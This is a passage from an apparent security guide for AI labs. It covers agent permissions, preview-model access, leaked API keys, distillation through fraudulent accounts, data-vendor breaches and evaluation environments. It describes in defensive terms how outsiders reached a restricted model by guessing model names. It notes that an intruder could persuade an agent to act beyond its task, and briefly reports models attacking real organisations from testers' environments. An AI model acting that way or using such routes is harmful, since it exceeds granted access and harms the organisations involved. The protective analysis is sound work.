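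To test this, testers should copy a fictional employee's logged-in session to another computer and ask the agent to read a private file. The request should fail until someone touches the security key. Testers should also try the agent's phone app and programming interface, because a check that exists only on the website is easy to avoid.

Touching a key takes little time. If 1,000 engineers each do it four times a day and lose ten seconds each time, the company loses about 11 hours of work a day, or 40 seconds per person. The interruptions matter more, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, and an agent that works overnight can't wait for someone to touch a key. Larch could ask for approval once at the start of each task and limit it to the repositories the task needs, for a few hours. Malware on Dana's own laptop could still wait until she approved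 a task and then use that access.

### Narrow rights for connected agents

If an intruder gets past all of these checks, the agent's permissions determine how much damage the intruder can do. An agent that fixes the help pages needs to read one repository and propose changes to it. It does not need to approve its own changes, edit the build instructions or read the settings of other projects. The agent token stolen from LiteLLM in October had no such limits.

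Larch can check this by giving an invented employee the usual permissions and asking the agent to list every repository it can open. The tester then asks the agent to read a file outside its task, approve a change and alter a setting. The code store should block all three requests. Relying on the agent to decline isn't enough, because an intruder might persuade it to comply or use its token directly. The tester should also open a pull request from the agent's account and check that the automatic tests run without access to signing keys or other credentials.

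Narrow permissions make agents less useful, because many faults involve several projects and engineers would have to keep requesting access. OpenAI's customers face a similar choice with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits connections to the web and other services. The Hacker News notes that users who turn it on lose some useful features.

Limiting what agents can read is hardest for companies that keep most of their code in a single large repository, called a monorepo. OpenAI has one, and rootxharsh and colleagues opened their pull request in it. GitHub grants read access by repository, not by folder, so an agent that can read any part of a monorepo can read all of it. A lab with a monorepo could move its most sensitive training code into a separate repository, or give each agent a copy of only the folders it needs. Both options take continuing work, and engineers would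 lose some of the convenience of keeping the code in one place.

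## Giving partners and testers early access to a model

Labs often let chosen outsiders use a model before its release, or use one they don't intend to release. These previews give partners time to prepare, but every account is another way to reach the model. Someone who gets hold of an account can use the model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, a private online group reportedly did this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it.

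### How a preview programme works

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

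These partners could use the model through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests to a model, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each of the four services has its own accounts and credentials, so a rule about who may use the model has to work on all of them.

Suppose the invented lab Larch gives a company that makes hospital software an account to use its new model. Omar, who runs the company's security team, invites ten colleagues. One of them creates an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a login. She pastes it into a script that checks the company's code every night. Larch chose the company, but Omar chose the people, and a colleague whose name Larch may not know decided where to keep the key.

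### The first two weeks of Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview since its announcement. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, the channel gathers intelligence on unreleased AI models. VKTR reports that the group tried several approaches before it succeeded by using the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

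The group also had to work out where the model was online, and made an "educated guess" from the format of the web addresses Anthropic used for other models, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the guess drew on material hackers had taken from Mercor, the training-data supplier.

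Accounts differ on how the group got in. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says it used the contractor's credentials. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, an outside commentator, told eSecurity Planet that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Both could be true, because many AI services use one address for all their models, and each request includes the name of the model that should answer it. Someone with a working credential for one model can try the name of another.

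Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or anything beyond that vendor. It did not confirm how the group got in, whether Anthropic had ended the access, or what the group had done with the model.

The rest came from the group, which told Bloomberg that it had used the model only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and still had access when the story appeared. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* adds that the group avoided hacking partly to escape notice, and that a person connected with it claimed access to other unreleased models too. The live demonstration is good evidence that the access was real. The claim of harmless use is less well supported, since the group had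 a strong motive to make it and only Anthropic's logs could confirm or refute it.

The Next Web later reported that contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key, which fits the group's story. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a full account of the investigation, so it is still unclear why the key worked for a restricted model, or whether the claim about other models was true.

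David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a fair worry about previews in general, but this group reportedly got in through a vendor that worked for Anthropic, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have kept it out. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, but it would be prudent for a lab to plan as if he were right.

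Members of the U.S. House of Representatives acknowledged in a letter that the incident was not theft of weights, but saw it as a sign that restricted models become targets soon after people learn what they can do. People had known what Mythos could do for 12 days before its launch, because Anthropic had left the draft announcement open on its website. The incident is some of the better evidence that breaches begin outside the systems that store the weights, since even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented it.

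### Why a hidden address does not protect a model

For each request, Larch's server should check whose key was sent and then whether that person may use the requested model. If it skips the second check, anyone with a key for Larch's cheapest public model can use its most dangerous unreleased model if they know that model's name.

Names are easy to guess because engineers like them to be orderly. Suppose Larch builds each name from one of ten trees, one of five version numbers and a date within the past 60 days. A program that tries one name a second would get through all 3,000 possibilities in 50 minutes. Someone who has seen a few of Larch's earlier names might need only a handful of tries.

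If Larch used a long random name instead, nobody could guess it, but it would still end up in partners' scripts, error messages and screenshots, where anyone who saw it could use it. Larch also couldn't shut out one person without changing the name for everybody.

Secrecy helps even less once the restricted model is a known product. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Both names are public, so protecting Mythos has to depend on checking who requests access.

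The server should keep a list of the accounts that may use each model and check it on every request. A new model's list should start empty. If an account isn't on the list, the server should return the same error as for a model that doesn't exist, so that people can't confirm a guessed name. To test this, Larch can use a key from an ordinary vendor account to request the preview model by its exact name, and check that the request fails through Larch's own API, every cloud service that offers the model and every internal tool that vendors can open.

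A check like this would have stopped the Discord group if the contractor's key was meant for other models. If Anthropic had given the vendor access to Mythos for its work, the key would have passed the check, and Anthropic would have needed some way to notice that the wrong people were using the key.

### Knowing who is using the model

Each person at a partner should have their own account, and each program its own key, with a named person responsible for it. When ten people share one key, a lab can't tell which of them leaked it, and it can't cancel one person's access without interrupting the other nine. Omar would have to send Larch a list of names and update it when someone leaves. This is tedious, but it makes him consider whether all ten need the model.

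Device checks make a copied key less useful. Larch can accept requests only from the partner's own network or from computers that hold a second credential in a chip it can't be copied from. A stranger who finds the key in a script then can't use it from their own computer. These checks don't stop a contractor who passes on answers from an approved laptop, and they are awkward for partners whose programs run on rented cloud machines with changing addresses.

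Preview access should also expire on a set date unless someone renews it. People stop keeping track of programmes like this, and a tester can finish the work, change jobs and leave a working key behind. Thirty days is a reasonable starting point, because the partner is already in regular contact with the lab.

Most monitoring of AI use looks for dangerous requests, such as attempts to write malware, so it would probably have missed a group that was building simple websites. For previews, a better alert comes from comparing the accounts that received answers from the model, whatever they asked, with the accounts that should have access. A program can do this once a day and report any difference. It can also report a key that is suddenly used from a new country, a vendor that starts working at odd hours, or a run of failed requests for models that don't exist. Somebody needs to keep the list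 of accounts that should have access separately from the server's permissions. Otherwise, a mistake in those permissions will also be in the list, and the comparison will miss it.

If all this fails, the lab can still switch the model off, which it could not do with stolen weights. However, partners who depend on the model for defence would lose it at the same moment as the intruder. Anthropic disabled its newest Mythos and Fable models worldwide on 12 June 2026, though because of US export restrictions rather than an intrusion, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

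### Keys that staff and partners expose

An intruder who finds a published key doesn't need a contact inside a vendor. Keys were published this way at least twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported on 1 May that an xAI employee had left a key in a public repository on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, found that the key worked for at least 60 models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and models that seemed to be made for SpaceX and Tesla.

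GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, so GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to use xAI's bug bounty programme, but the repository disappeared within hours.

On 13 July an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body that Musk had led, published a script that contained another xAI key. Krebs reported that this key worked for at least 52 models, the newest of which was four days old. The employee removed the repository after a warning, but the key still worked when Krebs published his story.

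The two cases have the same faults. Each key gave access to dozens of models when its owner probably needed only a few, so one careless upload exposed most of what xAI had built. In both cases, the person who made the mistake also got a warning before anyone who cancelled the key did. That person could hide the file, but deleting a file doesn't remove copies of it, as LiteLLM found with its master key. With a 30-day limit, the first key would have expired by 1 April at the latest, even if nobody had read the warning.

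Finding exposed keys depends mostly on making them easy to recognise. If every Larch key begins with the same few letters, a scanner can pick them out of millions of files with few false alarms. GitHub runs a service that looks for such patterns in public code and notifies the company that issued the key. Larch can connect those notices to a program that cancels the key without waiting for an employee to read an email. It should handle warnings from outsiders the same way. They need an obvious address to write to and shouldn't have to register for a bounty programme first.

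After cancelling a key and confirming that it no longer works, Larch should check the logs to see which models the key was used to access and from where. The replacement key should cover only the models its owner uses. Automatic cancellation will sometimes break a partner's nightly job, but this is a minor nuisance because no hospital or bank should depend on a preview yet. Larch can't scan partners' private repositories, so its agreement with them should require them to scan their own and report any exposed key within hours.

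### Copying a model through its answers

Some people misuse accounts to collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Labs distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the American labs object to competitors doing it through accounts opened under false pretences.

In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, TechInformed reports. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

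| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Some of the evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grades for other models' answers | Accounts with identical patterns and shared payment methods; request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, control of a computer | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
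| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Anthropic caught MiniMax while the collection was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that reacts this fast would presumably value an account with access to a model weeks before its release.

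In a later, larger case, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The accusation was in a letter dated 10 June, which Freifeld saw. The total is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, as many as a busy programmer might send. A per-account limit low enough to slow the operation would also have inconvenienced many honest customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of slightly varied versions of the same request.

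Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so buyers there go through intermediaries. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Estimates of the trade's size are rough. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a different number, "over 10,800", in its summary.

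In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies: Alibaba, the three from February, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that distillation is central to how these companies develop their models, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switch automatically to another route when a lab blocks one. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, says the activity has been going on since late 2024.

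Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry.

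Tian is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, and Fortune (2026) presented the February dispute as partly about where theft ends and standard practice begins. But Tian's defence doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and hidden locations, which break the labs' terms whatever the buyer does with the answers. The attributions are harder for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and the agencies may have relied partly on what the labs gave them. The counts of exchanges also don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result, so they aren't enough to support the claim that distillation is the core of six companies' strategies.

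According to Anthropic's February post, the fraudulent accounts most often came in as accounts for education, security research and start-ups, where a lab offers better terms to people it wants to help. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. A preview for security researchers is a similar offer but gives access to something much more valuable, so Larch should confirm that an applicant exists, does the work it describes and has a real person responsible for the account. Larch should also record why each partner joined, so that it can question requests that don't fit that purpose, such as a request for thousands of worked solutions in mathematics from a company that joined to scan its own code.

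### How many partners to admit

Anthropic has good reasons to keep admitting partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so organisations outside the programme had limited time to prepare. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

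The argument for keeping the list short is that someone will eventually lose or share a key. The House letter said the White House had reportedly opposed a wider release of Mythos, and it asked for clear criteria on when to expand, limit or delay access. On 2 June, after working with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list. Axios reported that OpenAI chose a tiered release for its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

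A rough calculation suggests that the number of people matters more than the number of organisations. It assumes that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, independently of everyone else. The real figure is unknown, but other figures would give a similar comparison.

| Partners | People with access at each | People in total | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
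|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 63% |

A lab could admit four times as many partners and still lower its risk if each gave access to five people instead of 40. A leak would still be more likely than not, and the Discord group reportedly had access for two weeks, so the lab should put as much effort into noticing and ending misuse within a day as into preventing it.

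Labs should also consider what a partner can do with the model. Anthropic says the model now finds flaws faster than people can check, report and repair them. An organisation with no staff to make repairs gains little from a preview, yet it adds as many accounts as one that repairs flaws quickly. It also builds up a list of its own unrepaired flaws, which would be useful to an intruder.

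## Sharing work with contractors and data vendors

Data vendors find people to write and grade training examples for AI labs. Those people can't do the work without seeing some of a lab's plans, so the vendor learns what the lab wants its next model to be good at. In March 2026 an intruder breached Mercor, a vendor whose clients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### What vendors do and what they hold

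Models learn much of their professional skill from examples that specialists write and from specialists' grades of the models' answers. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour for this work in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor draws on more than five million experts and has done most of its work so far for frontier labs.

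Suppose the invented lab Larch wants its model to give better advice about heart disease. It sends a vendor a set of questions, some answers from an unreleased model, and a guide explaining how to grade them. The vendor recruits Priya, a cardiologist. It checks her passport, interviews her on video and gives her the guide. While she works, a program on her laptop takes regular screenshots so that the vendor can check the hours she bills. A few weeks later, the vendor has a collection that would interest several kinds of thief:

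| What the vendor holds | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Task instructions | See which skills Larch is trying to improve, and so where its model is weak |
| Grading rules | Train another model to the same standard |
| Project names | Connect a project to Larch and learn of an unannounced product |
| Workers' identities | Commit fraud in Priya's name, or find people to bribe |
| Screen recordings | Read the instructions and rules, plus whatever else was on her screen |

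### The Mercor breach

Mercor was one of the companies that installed the poisoned version of LiteLLM in March. The package was on PyPI only briefly, but according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Some of the credentials that the malware collected presumably still worked days after the package was gone from PyPI.

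Mercor confirmed the incident at the start of April and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. By then the extortion gang Lapsus$ was claiming to have Mercor's files. The gang posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

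Nobody has publicly explained how Lapsus$ got the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack. Both groups could be involved, since researchers at the security company Wiz believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

Most of the figures that circulated afterwards came from the attackers or from people suing Mercor:

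| Figure | Where it comes from | Has Mercor confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 terabytes in total | Lapsus$ | No. It has confirmed a download but not the amount |
| 939 gigabytes of source code | Attackers' claims and court filings | No |
| 211 gigabytes of user database | Attackers' claims and court filings | No |
| About 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Attackers' claims and court filings | No |
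| More than 40,000 people affected | A lawsuit | No. It says only "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |

The breakdown appears in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which also reported that Mercor itself had found about four terabytes exposed. That seems to be a mistake, since TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted two days later that Mercor had not validated the gang's claim.

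The claimed total of four terabytes is possible. Sending that much in seven days takes an average of about 53 megabits a second, which a cloud server can easily sustain. A cap of 10 megabits a second would have limited the week's theft to about 756 gigabytes. That would have prevented the theft of most of the videos, but the attackers could still have taken the whole user database in two days.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's summary of a WIRED report. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later said it had ended the relationship as part of its security review.

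Workers began suing Mercor on 1 April. One worker, Lisa Gill, filed on behalf of the 40,000 people in the table. By 22 April the company faced at least seven proposed class actions (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). Some claims go well beyond the breach. Teiss reports allegations that Mercor monitored contractors, shared their data with clients and trained AI systems on interview recordings without telling them clearly enough. Mercor denies this and calls the claims speculative. Some cases may move to arbitration because Mercor's agreement with workers requires it, according to ClaimsHero, a firm that recruits claimants and so has an interest in the outcome.

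On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had finished its investigation and found no evidence of fraud using the stolen data. It said the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's. Its account of the workers may be compatible with the lawsuit's, since 40,000 is less than one percent of five million. Mercor also wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor was excluding Meta.

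The labs don't appear to have published any findings, so the most serious question about the breach, how much of their research it exposed, is still open. The Next Web described a possible loss of data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies, which would be a major theft of algorithmic insights, but nobody has publicly identified a method that a rival learned this way. The breach is good evidence that an intruder can get close to several labs' research without entering any of their networks, though it is weak evidence of how much research was there to take.

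Losing Meta did little visible damage to Mercor. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of a report by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). In November it raised money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier. So a lab can't assume that fear of losing business will make a vendor careful, and has to write its requirements into the contract.

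### The Scale AI documents

In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, another large data vendor, was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, a system contractors called "incredibly janky". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the journalists read thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects.

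A shared link is as easy to pass on as a hidden model address. Vendors with thousands of short-term workers may still share work by link so that they don't have to create an account for each one.

Some of the files were also editable. A stranger could have changed the instructions, and workers would then have taught a model to follow the stranger's rules. There is no sign that anyone did, but tampering like this could be harder to notice than theft, because the bad examples would come from honest workers following their instructions.

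Larch can easily test for this by asking someone to join a project as an ordinary worker, collect every link the vendor sends, and check that none of them opens in a browser that isn't logged in to anything.

### When several labs use one vendor

Mercor's customers compete with each other, yet one intruder may have reached material from several of them in the same week. About 91 percent of its revenue in early 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. A careful lab could still lose its grading rules to a thief looking for a competitor's.

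A lab's competitor can also buy a stake in a vendor they share. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, while Scale's known customers included Google and OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, though a spokesperson said this had begun before the deal.

Using many vendors spreads the work but adds places where a breach can start. Suppose Larch has 20 vendors, each with a 3 percent chance of a breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that no vendor is breached that year is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent, which leaves about a 46 percent chance of at least one breach.

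Vendors that run the same software are not independent. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* cites an estimate by Wiz that LiteLLM is present in about 36 percent of cloud environments. At that rate, about seven of Larch's 20 vendors would have it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone poisons the library and gets into all seven. Each vendor's total risk stays at 3 percent, so only the connection between them changes:

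| Assumption | At least one breach in a year | Seven or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 vendors are independent | 46% | About 1 in 800,000 |
| Seven share a library that can fail for all of them at once | 42% | About 1 in 100 |
| All 20 share one library, which is their only risk | 3% | 3 in 100 |

Every row has the same average of 0.6 breached vendors a year. Shared software slightly lowers the chance of having any breach, but it makes a disastrous year thousands of times more likely. In such a year, a security team that had planned for one vendor incident at a time would have to deal with seven in the same week.

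The middle row is simplified, because a vendor with pinned versions might escape. It also leaves out other links between vendors. TechInformed cites a timeline from Datadog, a monitoring company, in which the same campaign moved from Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March and to a third product, Telnyx, on 27 March. One attacker could therefore have hit vendors with no software in common within nine days.

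Larch should ask each vendor for a list of the outside software it depends on and add the shared items to its graph. A library that seven vendors depend on deserves more attention than any one of those vendors.

### Sending less and splitting the work

The easiest way to protect information is to leave it out of what contractors receive. Priya needs the questions and the grading guide. She doesn't need to know that the customer is Larch, which version of the model wrote the answers, or why Larch is interested in heart disease this month. The project name can be two random words.

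There is a limit to this, because graders need detailed rules to agree with each other, and those rules are what a competitor would most like to read. Larch can still limit how many of them the vendor has at any time. If a vendor keeps two years of finished projects, a week's access gives an intruder all of them. If it deletes each batch 30 days after delivery, the intruder gets about a month's work. Larch should check the deletion by asking for an old file and confirming that the vendor can't produce it, even from backups.

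Splitting a project between vendors is less clearly better. With one vendor, Larch has a 3 percent chance each year of losing everything. If it instead gives a quarter of the project to each of four independent vendors, the average loss stays the same. The chance of losing the whole project falls below one in a million, but the chance of losing at least a quarter of it rises to about 11 percent.

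Splitting work among vendors therefore makes sense when the whole is worth much more than its parts. For instance, a complete list of the skills Larch is working on shows its strategy in a way that a quarter of the list doesn't. Splitting does harm when each part gives away the main idea, such as an unusual grading method that every worker has to learn. In that case Larch should choose one vendor and inspect it thoroughly.

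### Keeping the work on the lab's own desktops

Larch can let Priya work on a remote desktop instead of sending files to the vendor. The documents stay on a computer that Larch runs, and her laptop receives only a picture of the screen. Larch turns off copying, printing and downloading, and it can end everyone's access at once. An intruder in the vendor's systems would then find Priya's personal details but few of Larch's instructions.

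Mercor's explanation of why its customers lost so little supports this approach. Mercor had a reason to play down the damage, but its explanation is specific, and its customers could check it against their own records.

A remote desktop doesn't prevent Priya from photographing her screen with a phone. The vendor's monitoring program is a less obvious gap. If it takes screenshots of her laptop, the images sent to the vendor will include Larch's desktop. According to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, the allegations against Mercor include the exposure of workers' computer screenshots. Larch should require the vendor to turn such programs off during Larch's projects, and should instead give the vendor a record of hours worked from the remote desktop.

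Remote desktops also put outsiders on machines that Larch owns, so the desktops need a separate network with no route to the code store or to models the project doesn't use. The people who reportedly reached Mythos Preview used a contractor's access. Remote desktops are slow on a poor internet connection, which costs workers money if the vendor pays by the task.

### Accounts that end with the job

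Workers, like preview partners, need individual accounts with an expiry date, which for workers should be the project's last day. Expiry matters more for contractors than for employees, because Larch's personnel department doesn't know when a vendor's worker leaves.

Old accounts build up quickly. As a rough example, if 1,000 people work on Larch's projects and stay for 90 days on average, about 11 leave every day. If the vendor sends an updated list once a week, a departed worker's account stays open for three and a half days on average, so at any moment about 39 people who no longer work for the vendor can still log in. A daily automatic update would reduce that number to five or six.

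Besides closing a departing worker's account, Larch has to end any open sessions, cancel any keys the worker created, remove the worker from shared documents and chat channels, and reclaim any equipment. A tester can check that sessions and keys are revoked by keeping a copy of an invented worker's session and keys, having the vendor report that the worker has left, and trying the copies the next day.

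None of this recovers files that the person has already copied. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, alleging that the employee had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, some about a large customer. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's claim that Mercor's lawyer had "conceded" the files were still on the employee's personal Google Drive. These are one competitor's allegations against another, but the situation is plausible because people who know a customer's projects are valuable to the next vendor that wants its business. Such copying is best prevented before the person leaves, by blocking personal storage services on the machines that hold the work.

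### Breach notice within a day

A vendor that finds an intruder usually wants to know what the intruder took before it tells anyone. Mercor called its review of the stolen data time-consuming and said accuracy mattered. Waiting for such a review is reasonable before issuing a final report, but it delays a warning too long.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days after the intruder's last known access to Mercor. The group that gained access to the model that day reportedly used material stolen from Mercor to guess the model's address. If so, the lab had about a week to change whatever the stolen files had revealed.

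Larch's contracts should therefore require two notices from a vendor that suspects a breach. The first, due within 24 hours, says which systems are involved and which of Larch's files and credentials were on them, even if the vendor isn't sure that anyone took them. The second gives the full findings and can follow weeks later. Larch has to accept some false alarms and shouldn't punish a vendor for them, or the vendor will wait until it is certain. Mercor says it was in direct and regular contact with its customers throughout, but the date of its first warning to them isn't public.

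### Rehearsing the end of a contract

A lab may have to drop a vendor overnight, as Meta did after the breach, or the vendor may close. In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama, a firm that labels training data, was winding down and selling its assets. When a vendor closes, the staff who promised to delete a lab's files may leave before doing so.

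Larch can practise cutting off a vendor before a breach makes it necessary. It tries to turn off everything the vendor can reach, including accounts, keys, shared folders, chat channels and automatic data transfers, and a tester on the vendor's side notes what still works after an hour. The list of things to turn off usually has to come from the asset inventory, because the manager who set up a transfer two years ago may have left. Larch also records which projects stop and how long another vendor would need to take them over. If the switch would take three months, Larch will be tempted to stay with a breached vendor, so it should give a second firm enough work to keep it ready.

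Larch can encrypt files on the vendor's machines and keep control of the key. Withdrawing the key makes the stored copies unreadable, even if nobody at the vendor can be reached. It doesn't affect copies that someone has already opened and saved.

A real cut-off also stops the pay of workers who did nothing wrong. A contract that guarantees their pay for a notice period costs Larch little compared with the project and makes it easier to act quickly.

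### What monitoring does to workers

Labs want to know that the cardiologist grading their models' answers is a real cardiologist and isn't copying the questions. Vendors therefore collect workers' identity documents, recordings of their faces and voices, and images of their screens. If the attackers' breakdown of the Mercor data is right, interview videos and identity documents made up about three quarters of it. Some of the checks that protect labs from dishonest workers therefore produced most of the data the attackers claimed to have. Workers can't change their faces or voices after a theft, as a lab can change a password.

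Employees face a similar risk. In April 2026 Meta began recording its staff's computer activity in detail to train AI systems, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Meta paused the programme in June after sensitive data became visible across the company.

Much of this collection is unnecessary. Once a vendor has checked Priya's passport, it can keep a note that she passed and delete the scan, unless the law requires a copy. After deciding to hire her, it can also replace the recording of her interview with a note. On a remote desktop, Larch can log which files she opens without recording her face or anything else on her laptop. It can delete those logs after, say, 90 days unless it needs them for an investigation. Larch should also tell her in plain words what it records and who sees it. These limits make some fraud harder to prove, particularly when one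 person passes the interview and another does the work. Short live checks at random times would catch some of that fraud without leaving a recording.

Workers also need to hear about a breach early. Mercor emailed them in early April that it was investigating an incident, but it did not begin telling affected people which of their details the intruder had taken until 25 June, 87 days after the intrusion ended. The early email should advise people to freeze their credit, which stops most lenders from opening accounts in their name and is free in the United States.

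## Running evaluation environments in-house and at outside testers

Before a lab releases a model, it tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into computers. The machines, tasks and model access for these tests make up an evaluation environment. Labs run some of these environments themselves, and outside testers, including private firms and government institutes, run others. In 2026, models from several labs attacked real organisations from environments at two outside testers. A lab therefore has to control what a model can reach outside an evaluation environment, as well as protect the environment's contents from theft.

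### What the environment holds

An outside tester can do much of the evaluation work without the weights, by sending requests to the lab's servers as a preview partner would. But the tester may be using a version of the model that customers can't get, because labs turn off some safeguards to measure what the model can do without them.

| What the environment holds | Why someone would want it |
|---|---|
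| Access to an unreleased model | To use or study it before anyone else |
| A version with reduced safeguards | To get help that the public version would refuse |
| Test tasks and answer keys | To train a model on the answers so that it scores well |
| Credentials | To run models at the tester's expense or get into its other systems |
| Result logs | To learn where a model's defences fail, or to change an awkward result |

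Attackers have already targeted outside testers. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an address it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards.

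*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access. It puts evaluation data and results among the least risky overall, with a high rating only for accidental exposure. The framework, published in May with support from Google, deals mainly with human attackers and mistakes. It mentions misbehaving models but largely leaves them aside, and two months later the models' own actions were the more urgent problem.

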